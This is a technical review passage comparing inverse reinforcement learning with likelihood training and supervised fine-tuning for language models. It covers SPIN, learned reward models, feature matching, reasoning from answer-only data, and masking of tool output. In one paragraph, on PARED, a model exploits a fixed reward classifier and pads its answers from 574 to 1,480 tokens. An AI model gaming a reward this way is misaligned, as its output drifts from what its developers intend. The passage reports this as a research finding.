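The proof requires the reward model and the policy to have matching limits, but it doesn't require a large network or plentiful data. In this section's opening example, the two one-number models give different answers because their limits differ.

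SPIN is a method that treats each demonstration as preferable to a response sampled from the current model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average update of one version of SPIN equals that of supervised fine-tuning, whatever the size of the network. The only extra term is the average of ∇log π over the model's own texts, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. If the reward is log π, the second term of the inverse reinforcement learning gradient is zero for the same reason. So the equivalence holds in any network when the reward is written as the model's own log-probability, and a gap can arise only when the reward takes another form.

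### Why a separate reward can still help

In practice, two-stage methods often beat direct ones. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same choices as the direct method, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues studied this by training Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both methods to rule out differences between optimisers. The direct version trained on the human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the model generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst.

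With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage version had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when training used smaller fractions of the preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries barely changed the result, so extra samples alone don't explain the gap. A difference between reward models may help explain it. With the same starting point and data, a network with a separate output for the whole text predicted held-out choices better than one that scored texts by its token log-probabilities.

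Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking a summary is easier than writing one. They compare this with a maze, where a learner can recognise a good path just by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every position. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model can learn the check from few examples. Reinforcement learning then turns the learned reward into a policy, so the two-stage method searches only policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that the method is then maximum likelihood over this smaller set, provided the policy network can represent the soft-optimal policy and the log-probability of the best policy in the set is itself a simple reward.

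This fits the view that likelihood training is a limiting case. The network's bias toward simple functions, rather than a list of features or an explicit penalty, restricts the reward.

The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

| Task | Advantage of adding the two-stage step |
|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | About 1 point in win rate |
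| Summaries scored by overlap with a hidden reference | None |

Two-word summaries require little planning, so the policy is nearly as simple as the reward. The second test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. To compute this score, a reward model would need the reference summary for each post, and a model that had the reference could output it directly.

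Both results agree with the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model didn't have access to the reference, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked good summaries almost as well as large ones, which is more direct evidence that checking is simple in this task.

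The steady gap across data sizes is harder to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because the examples would determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues suggest that their largest dataset was still far too small for this. That is plausible, but then the experiment couldn't have counted against the hypothesis. A sharper test could use the number lists from earlier in this section, with the same check throughout. If easy checking explains the advantage, the advantage should grow as the lists get longer with the number of examples fixed, and shrink as examples are added with the list length fixed.

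## Whether other inverse reinforcement learning methods get more from the same examples

Since 2024, several groups have reported inverse reinforcement learning methods that beat likelihood training on the same demonstrations, which suggests that the equivalence does not hold in practice for every method.

If the reward is unrestricted, requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward can't improve on supervised fine-tuning, because every policy with positive probabilities meets that requirement. The requirement is a common reason to expect inverse reinforcement learning to get more from the same examples, and the overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives it too. In its formulation, inverse reinforcement learning has the same objective as supervised fine-tuning, with this requirement added as a constraint.

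Any gain must therefore come from a difference between the experiment and the theorem. The reward may be restricted, the network may be too small, training may stop before the optimum, or the method may use information that the demonstrations don't contain. The experiments also usually score answers to new questions, whereas the theorem is about the likelihood of the demonstrations. A model that fits its demonstrations less closely can do better on new questions.

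### Penalising the reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the penalised objective described earlier, which equals likelihood training when the penalty weight λ is zero. They used Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), news summaries (XSUM), summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and English-to-German translation (WMT22).

On the T5 models, the penalty raised task scores slightly and made the outputs noticeably more varied, as measured by Self-BLEU. This metric counts the word sequences that a model's outputs share. On PaLM 2, the penalised model did better at low sampling temperatures, although likelihood training was sometimes as good where scores were lower.

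The most detailed results are for translation. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Penalty weight λ | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood training) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 1 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

Choosing λ by the validation score gives λ = 0.5 and a test gain of 2.3 points. Every weight they tried beat likelihood training, so a lucky choice of λ doesn't explain the gain. They also ran versions that mixed in the model's own texts. These texts should have no effect when λ is zero, so the runs with λ at zero amount to repeats of likelihood training. Those runs scored between 32.3 and 32.8 on the test, which suggests that chance variation is smaller than the gain.

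Extra computation is also an unlikely explanation. An update required no sampling and took 4% to 44% longer than in likelihood training, depending on the size of the T5 model. On translation, likelihood training was already overfitting, and Wulfmeier and colleagues used early stopping to choose checkpoints.

Overfitting is a more plausible explanation. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, the model trained by likelihood got worse as training continued, while the one trained with the penalty didn't. The penalty may simply be a good regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely.

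As a check, Wulfmeier and colleagues added an entropy bonus to likelihood training. The loss for each demonstrated token was

−log π(a|s) − λ · (entropy of π in state s)

This baseline lost accuracy as λ rose, and with λ = 0.1 a large T5 model failed badly on XSUM. The loss may have put too much probability on tokens that were not demonstrated. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each state has one demonstrated token. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when that token has probability 0.81 and the other tokens share the rest equally. The chance of writing 20 tokens without picking one of those others is then under 2%.

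The penalty on rewards does no such damage. It leaves the likelihood solution unchanged in function space when there is no discount and each prompt has one response. The experiment therefore rules out one crude regulariser, but better ones, such as weight decay (which keeps the parameters small), might close the gap. The method no longer assumes an unrestricted reward, but its gain probably depends more on limited data and shared parameters.

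Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, in which a classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's texts and supplies the reward. On T5, the method had to start from a likelihood-trained model, and on XSUM it also benefited greatly from an added likelihood loss. It remained hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. These results don't show what adversarial training could do without likelihood training.

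Adding the model's own texts to the penalised method barely changed the mathematics score, though it increased variety. A possible reason comes from a toy experiment in which an agent moved along a path and 10% of its moves went wrong. Training on its own attempts raised its success rate by over 11% if it could return to the path after a mistake, but made little difference if it couldn't. A language model can't return either, because a wrong token stays in the text.

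The learned rewards did track quality better. With the model's own texts included, the reward for a Reddit summary had a rank correlation of 0.64 with its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with −0.05 for the reward from likelihood training. But likelihood training leaves arbitrary offsets in the logits that affect comparisons between prompts, so it would be fairer to compare log-probabilities of responses to the same prompt.

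### Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own texts

SPIN, the self-play method mentioned in the previous section, adds texts from an earlier version of the model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, the current model writes a response y′ to every prompt, and a new copy learns to favour the demonstration y over y′. The loss is

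log(1 + e^(−βd)), with d = log (p(y)/p_old(y)) − log (p(y′)/p_old(y′))

where β has the same role as in DPO. In function space with unlimited samples, the best new model is

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_data/p_old)^(1/β)

With β = 1, one round reaches the demonstrators' distribution p_data, which is also the likelihood solution. For other values, each round multiplies the remaining error in the log-probabilities by 1 − 1/β, apart from an additive constant, so the rounds converge only if β is above 1/2. In the toy case with β = 1/2, a model that starts with equal probabilities gives `aa` probability 0.727 after one round and returns to equal probabilities after two. Chen and colleagues prove that a model stops changing once it matches the demonstrators, but this doesn't guarantee that the rounds reach that point.

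SPIN does not meet the premise that training reaches its optimum, because in practice each round stops well before that point. As with the version of SPIN discussed earlier, the first update in a round has the same average direction as supervised fine-tuning. Later updates differ because y′ still comes from the old model, so training lowers the probability of texts the old model tended to write.

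Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned for one pass on about 200,000 dialogues. Using 50,000 prompts from those dialogues, SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full data gained no more than 1%, so extra passes probably don't explain SPIN's improvement. However, this comparison doesn't account for the additional computation SPIN uses to generate responses.

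*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same model and tested a version that draws new responses more often.

| Average benchmark score | Start | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, original experiment | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, repeated | 59.48 | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| New responses five times per round | 59.48 | 60.71 | 61.03 |

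In the repeat, SPIN gained 1.5 points over two rounds, compared with 4.0 originally. The two starting scores for the same model differ by 1.3 points, so details of the evaluation affect the scores almost as much as the method does. More frequent sampling gave no advantage after two rounds.

Li, Li and colleagues derived their version from inverse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty relative to a reference model. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the third is the only demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning gives that response probability one. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, their method gives it e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 0.91 when R/β is 3. The limit on the reward causes this difference, because without it the best reward would grow without bound and the reference model would have no effect on the solution.

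With fresh samples, their average gradient is also exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. Their algorithm differs only because it reuses older samples and applies a nonlinear loss. On Pythia-1.4B, supervised fine-tuning scored 37.27 on the same benchmarks, and the best of six settings with model samples scored 37.69. With only one score per setting, a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

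They also trained a separate reward model, which takes about as long as two runs of fine-tuning plus the time to generate responses. The resulting policy scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on an outside 7-billion-parameter reward model. But that model had also selected the 10,000 demonstrations, so an independent evaluation would give stronger evidence.

### Comparing texts by their features

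Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare whole passages instead of single tokens. Their method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), runs each passage through a frozen copy of the starting model and records the activity at three depths as a list of numbers φ. Training minimises the squared distance between the average φ of the model's completions and the φ of the demonstration. Each sampled completion ŷ receives the reward

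2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the other samples)

The first term favours completions that resemble the demonstration, and the second discourages completions that resemble one another. The samples are only eight tokens long and start at many points within each demonstration.

If the features are rich enough to distinguish any two distributions, this loss has the same minimum as likelihood training. A restricted model can still end up with a different distribution under each loss. For example, suppose the model in the toy case must give `a` the same probability at every token, and each finished text has its own feature. This loss is then lowest when that probability is 0.704, while likelihood training gives 0.688.

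EBFT improved the coding scores of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The reward for reinforcement learning was based on unit tests for code and BLEU for translation.

| Best result per method | Supervised fine-tuning | EBFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
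| Coding problems solved, one answer (%) | 48.3 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| Coding problems solved, 16 attempts (%) | 72.8 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Loss per token on new demonstrations | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| Problems solved after training on raw code (%) | 50.4 | 54.8 | not applicable |
| Translation quality (COMET) | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |

The third row is the most surprising. The loss is the average negative log-probability, so EBFT gave new demonstrations a higher likelihood than the training that directly maximises likelihood, with a typical probability per token of 0.81 instead of 0.75. Two passes of supervised fine-tuning had therefore not found the best predictor this network could represent. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues acknowledge in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, that perfect likelihood training would recover the data distribution, but real models always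 keep some error.

Both methods made two passes over the data, but EBFT's updates were slower because it also generated samples. Fine-tuning for the same total computing time would be a fairer comparison. Knowledge stored in the feature network explains little of the gain, because a feature network with random weights did only modestly worse and one with 7 billion parameters did no better. On raw code, the two methods had almost the same loss on new text (0.501 and 0.499), yet EBFT solved more problems, so better likelihood can't fully explain the gain either.

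*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward much more. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight features, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier uses these features to distinguish demonstrations from the model's responses, and the reward is the log of the probability it assigns to a response being a demonstration. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers to adults and children. The table shows how often each version of Qwen2.5-3B beat the starting model, as judged by a Gemini model.

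| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | PARED alone (%) | PARED after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| 4,000 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 85.8 |

The restricted reward alone helps when there are few demonstrations but does worse than fine-tuning when there are many, as the limiting-case reading predicts. But PARED also used outside information, in the form of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the starting point was a smaller Gemma model, simply maximising those two scores after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8%. On Qwen, maximising the scores won 73.8% and PARED won 85.8%, so the outside scores don't fully explain PARED's results.

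The restricted reward could also be exploited. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, longer answers scored better, and the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. Its win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training prevented this exploitation.

### When demonstrations leave out the reasoning

The largest gains come from tasks where the model reasons before it answers but the demonstrations contain only answers. The equivalence assumes that demonstrations include every token the model writes. If they omit the reasoning, the likelihood of an answer is a sum over all possible reasoning texts, as with the hidden symbols in the previous section, and this sum has too many terms to compute. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids it by training the model to answer immediately.

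*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to approximate the sum. Its method learns a reward for answers alone, then uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning and the answer together. The gradient has the usual form, a difference between a term for the demonstrators' answers and a term for the model's, so in theory the method is another way to maximize likelihood.

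The practical method replaces the reward with a critic that compares the two answers. Relative to other methods that don't check answers automatically, it improved accuracy by 13.7% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and by 8.2% on general mathematics.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to tell reference answers from the model's and uses the judge's probability as the reward. The last column below shows results for reinforcement learning with an exact check of each answer.

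| Score out of 100 | Supervised fine-tuning | Judge the size of the model | Larger judge | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown in code, with partial credit | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Bou and colleagues turned reasoning off for the supervised models. On multiplication, those models had to write the product immediately, while the judge-trained model could first write up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Much of the gap may therefore come from reasoning. The chemistry result supports this, because supervised fine-tuning did better on a task where direct answers seem to be enough.

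The judges also had information beyond the examples. The larger Countdown judge had nearly 19 times as many parameters as the model it trained, and its prompt stated the rules for a valid solution, so it could check answers without inferring the rules from examples. But a judge the same size as the model also produced large gains, so the judge's size isn't the main explanation.

### What a fair comparison needs

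Both methods should start from the same model and demonstrations, have access to the same outside models, and be allowed to reason before answering. Likelihood training also needs its own search over learning rates, regularisers, numbers of passes and sampling temperatures. Total computing time, including sampling, should match, and each result should come from several runs. None of these experiments meets all these conditions.

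Reporting the likelihood of new demonstrations alongside task scores would help explain any remaining gap. A higher likelihood than likelihood training achieves, as in the EBFT coding experiment, shows that likelihood training fell short of its own objective. If the likelihood is lower but the task score is higher, the method has improved something that likelihood doesn't measure.

Another control could separate the effect of a reward from the effect of training on the model's own texts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trains a model on its own texts without an explicit reward. As *iSDFT* (2026) explains, the model writes a response without seeing a demonstration, and training moves each next-token distribution towards the one the same model gives with a demonstration in its prompt. If this method performed as well as an inverse reinforcement learning method on the same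 data, we would not need the learned reward to explain the gain.

Experiments should also vary the number of demonstrations. A gap caused by too few examples should shrink as examples are added, but one caused by missing reasoning could remain, because more answers don't supply the steps that led to them.

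## What changes when the next state is not determined by the token

When a language model writes alone, each token determines the next state. Many current models also run programs, search the web and talk to people. For example, a model writes a search query, an outside system adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The states still form a tree because the text records everything that happened, but the last token of a query can lead to many branches.

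Even when a tool always returns the same result for the same input, the text so far may not determine that result. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that a terminal's output reveals only part of the machine's state. A command to list the files in a folder has one correct result, but a model that has never seen the folder can't know that result.

### A gamble that separates the two forms

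Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 4 or −4 with equal probability. In causal-entropy IRL, the risky action is worth its average reward of 0, so the soft-optimal policy chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

Trajectory-level IRL weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward times the probability of its random outcomes. The safe action has weight e = 2.72, a win has ½e⁴ = 27.30 and a loss has ½e⁻⁴ = 0.01. The risky action therefore gets 27.31 of the total weight of 30.03, or about 91%.

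| | Value of the risky action | Probability of choosing it | Predicted chance of winning after choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-entropy IRL | 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Trajectory-level IRL | 3.31 | 0.91 | 0.9997 |

No agent could behave as the second row predicts. Even one that always gambled would win only half the time.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the outcome's probability P inside the exponential, which turns the weight into exp(R + log P). An unlikely outcome then carries a penalty of −log P, as if the agent could choose to be lucky by accepting a lower reward. Here the penalty for a win is log 2, or 0.69, which reduces its reward from 4 to 3.31.

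In the paper's example, two paths lead to a goal with a reward of 1. The long path always reaches it. The shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100, so its expected reward is −49.5. The trajectory form values the shortcut at about 1 − log 2, or 0.31, because the bad outcome has almost no weight, and changing −100 to −1,000 would make no practical difference. If discounting reduces the long path's reward below 0.31, the trajectory form favours the shortcut.

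*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general formula for the trajectory form at temperature τ:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log (average of exp(V(s′)/τ))

The causal form instead uses the plain average of V(s′), which is lower whenever the possible next states differ in V. At a very low temperature, the trajectory form bases an action's value on its best possible outcome, however unlikely, and at a very high temperature it approaches the plain average.

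According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), the trajectory form in effect assumes that the agent controls the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the trajectory form from a single principle that makes the penalty explicit. Among all distributions over trajectories with the demonstrators' average features, it is the closest in KL divergence to q, the product of the environment's transition probabilities alone. With a fixed starting state, this divergence splits into two parts:

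KL(p ‖ q) = −(causal entropy) + average KL of p's transitions from the true ones

The trajectory form minimises the sum, so it can change the transitions when this lowers the rest of the sum by more than it raises the second term. The causal form keeps the second term at zero. In the gamble, changing the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9997 raises the second term by 0.69 and the expected reward from 0 to almost 4.

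Snoswell and colleagues rightly present the result as a rigorous basis for the 2008 model. But if an agent can't change the transitions at all, staying close to the true ones is not enough.

### When the difference disappears

Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) note in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two forms are identical when every transition probability is 0 or 1. The two forms also recover the same policy in a random environment if the reward is unrestricted and the demonstrations are unlimited. With the log-probability reward, the trajectory form weights each trajectory by the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. These weights already sum to one and give the true distribution of the demonstrations, so no other reward can fit better.

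A method can recover the policy without recovering the reward. Suppose the demonstrators take the gamble 27% of the time, win half of those gambles, and act once more after seeing the outcome, so that the reward can depend on it. Because wins and losses are equally common, the trajectory form gives them the same total reward, which is 0 if the safe action earns 1. That reward reproduces the demonstrators' choices but doesn't reflect their preference for winning. The causal form can't identify that preference either, because any two outcome rewards that average 0 fit equally well.

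If the reward is restricted, the two forms can give different results even with unlimited data. Suppose the reward must be a single weight θ times the payoff of 1, 4 or −4. The causal form recovers θ = 1 and the correct 27% probability of gambling. The trajectory form gives θ = 0.029 and predicts that the agent gambles 49% of the time. The trajectory form assumes that the agent can make wins more likely, so frequent losses imply that the agent hardly cares about the payoff.

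### Lucky results in a small sample

With few demonstrations, good outcomes may occur more often than the true odds imply. Suppose eight people each either guess an answer or search for it, and a search finds a useful page half the time. Four guess and four search, and three of the four searches succeed.

Both forms give searching a probability of 1/2. With an unrestricted reward, the trajectory form matches how often each pair of text so far and next token occurs. It therefore also matches the action frequencies in every state the demonstrators reached, so luck in the sample doesn't distort the action probabilities.

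The trajectory form distorts the reward to fit the lucky sample. It can assign a separate reward to what people write after each search result, and it gives a successful search log 3 more total reward than a failed one, so it predicts that three quarters of searches succeed. The causal form takes the true odds as given, so the sample's luck does not affect its fit.

The error matters if someone uses the learned reward to train an agent. One reward that fits assigns log 2 to guessing, log 3 to a successful search and 0 to a failed one. At the true odds, searching has an expected reward of ½ log 3, or 0.55, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so a soft-optimal agent would search 46% of the time instead of the demonstrators' 50%. If all four searches had succeeded, the fitted reward for a failed search would fall without limit, and an agent facing the true odds would stop searching, even though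 half the demonstrators searched.

### Leaving tool output out of the loss

In a transcript with tool calls, the model's tokens are the actions and the tool's tokens come from the environment. Developers usually "mask" the tool's tokens, so they stay in the model's input but don't count in the loss. The loss then depends only on the likelihood of the actions, as in causal-entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward. Including the tool's tokens in the loss also trains the network to predict its environment.

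Masking the tool's tokens out of the loss does not change the learned policy if the next-token probabilities after each text can be set independently. After any given text, either the model or the tool writes next, so their probabilities are fitted separately. Masking can affect the policy learned from demonstrations only because a real network uses the same parameters for both.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats masking as a basic rule for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, argues that without masking, the model would memorise database contents and the updates would include tokens the model never chose.

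The second reason matters especially in reinforcement learning, where each token's update depends on how well the whole attempt went. Without masking, training on a successful attempt makes the search results in it more probable, as if the model had chosen them. This is similar to the trajectory form's error of giving the agent credit for luck.

Masking improved results in two experiments with search. In *Search-R1* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with masking averaged 43.1% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 34.3% without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller difference with a 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 36.1% with masking and 34.5% without it.

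Masking search results also improved performance in *SSRL* (2025), where the model writes the "search results" itself from memory. Those tokens are the model's actions, so the argument for masking outside text doesn't apply to them. Preventing wrong credit for outside text therefore can't be the only reason masking helps.

### Training on tool output as well

Two experiments from 2026 add the ordinary likelihood of terminal output to the loss, so the update for each token of that output doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded.

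Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal transcripts, either masking the terminal's output or including it in the loss. They then applied the same reinforcement learning (GRPO) to both versions, with no loss on terminal output. They tested the models on 89 terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 225 code-editing tasks.

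| Tasks solved after reinforcement learning (%) | Output masked in fine-tuning | Output included |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, terminal, one attempt | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4B, terminal, 16 attempts | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, terminal, one attempt | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B, terminal, 16 attempts | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| 4B, code editing, one attempt | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 8B, code editing, one attempt | 12.7 | 14.2 |

Including the output gave no clear benefit before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it helped the smaller model on both kinds of task, but results for the larger model were mixed. The 3.4-point gap at 16 attempts is a difference of three tasks, 24 instead of 21. The published error estimates cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, so they may understate the uncertainty.

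Zhang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two parts of the loss. It was 0.83 before fine-tuning and fell to the level of noise within 20 steps. In function space it would be zero throughout. Training on actions alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before fine-tuning, which could not happen if each prediction had its own parameters.

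It is less clear why including the output helps later. When Zhang and colleagues paired actions with output from other transcripts, the 8B model's one-attempt score after fine-tuning fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. Replacing the output with unrelated system logs left the score at 7.9%. They don't report results for either version after reinforcement learning, where the main benefit appeared, so the gains may not depend on learning what commands do.

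Shrivastava and colleagues instead added the prediction loss during reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised one-attempt success from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8B model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14B model. An 8B model that had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to their own 8B model after action-only fine-tuning, and it scored 9.6%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary GRPO. The extra loss may therefore help most when a model has little experience with terminals.

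The weight on the loss also matters. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into issuing commands with predictable but useless output.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) addresses another difficulty, that much tool output consists of identifiers and random strings that no model could predict. For a token with probability p, the paper replaces the loss −log p with 1 − p, and it ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The new loss reduces the magnitude of the gradient on the token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token in a random string to which the model gives probability 0.001, the gradient is a thousand times smaller.

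Minimizing the new loss, 1 − p, does not generally recover the true probabilities. If a tool returns one result 60% of the time and another 40%, the average of −log p is lowest when the model assigns those probabilities, but the average of 1 − p is lowest when it assigns probability one to the more common result.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Masking controls which tokens a model learns to predict, but the model still reads its own earlier tokens and may draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

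A model trained on these recordings opens each box half the time, which is the best it can do without the expert's knowledge. It also learns that the opened box always contains the prize. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty after picking a box at random, although the true chance is one half.

The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's own choice is not evidence, because the model had no such knowledge. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

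- if the expert acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- if the model acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the model imposed it rather than observed it. Ordinary likelihood training on the recordings teaches the model to treat actions as observations, even in situations where it needs to treat them as interventions.

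Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts with no information, picks a machine and wins nothing. The second rule lowers the probability that this machine is the best from 0.20 to 0.08. The first rule raises it to 0.33 because the imitator counts its own choice as expert advice, and the chance of picking the same machine again rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Imitators using the first rule settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, while all three imitators using the second rule moved towards the best one.

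More demonstrations don't solve this problem. In the recordings, every choice leads to a prize, but the imitator has even odds of getting one, so the demonstrations don't follow the transition probabilities it will face. If the reward can depend on the contents of the box, trajectory-level IRL would treat the expert's knowledge as luck and push the reward for finding a frog towards minus infinity.

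The problem also affects the choice of transcripts for learning to predict tool output. A model trained on transcripts from experts with private knowledge would learn that the experts' choices usually work. Shrivastava and colleagues use transcripts of the model's own actions, so the results reflect what happens when that model acts. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which presumably had little private knowledge of the machine, so the distortion is probably small.

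Ortega and colleagues propose that the model should act for itself during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what to do next. Recorded demonstrations alone can't provide this guidance, and the researchers left the general offline problem open. The error is small when the observations reveal what the expert knew, as when a user states the task fully in the prompt.

### Reading a reward from the logits

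Likelihood training on the model's tokens still fits a soft-optimal policy, because the log-probability reward works with any transition probabilities.

Other rewards are harder to recover. At the token that sends a query, recovering the reward requires averaging the soft value over every result the tool might return, but a transcript contains only one. A developer could repeat a search many times and average the soft values, but can't repeat a sent message or a person's reply in the same way.

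A model of the environment could supply the missing results. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses such a model for a different purpose. A separate network predicts what each candidate action would lead to, and a value function scores the prediction. Recovering a reward this way would require predictions with realistic probabilities, which the 1 − p loss doesn't encourage.

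Using the soft value of the observed result in place of the average brings back the formula for the endogenous reward, the total log-probability of the model's tokens plus V(start). In the gamble, this gives the risky action a total of 0 after both a win and a loss, although the true rewards are 4 and −4. Correcting the total requires an extra term for every tool call:

V(observed result) − average of V(s′)

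This term depends on the offsets in the logits, which likelihood training leaves arbitrary. In ordinary text, the offsets cancel when we compare two responses to the same prompt, but after a tool call they do not. Suppose a search has two equally likely results, and we add 10 to every logit in the state that follows the first. The model behaves as before, but transcripts with the first result gain 5 in total reward and those with the second lose 5.

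The accuracy theorem of Li, Xu and colleagues therefore doesn't extend to transcripts with random tool output, because it requires the offsets to cancel, and here they cancel only on average over the tool's results. The logits can still show which of two plans has the higher expected reward, but not which of two search results leads to higher expected reward.
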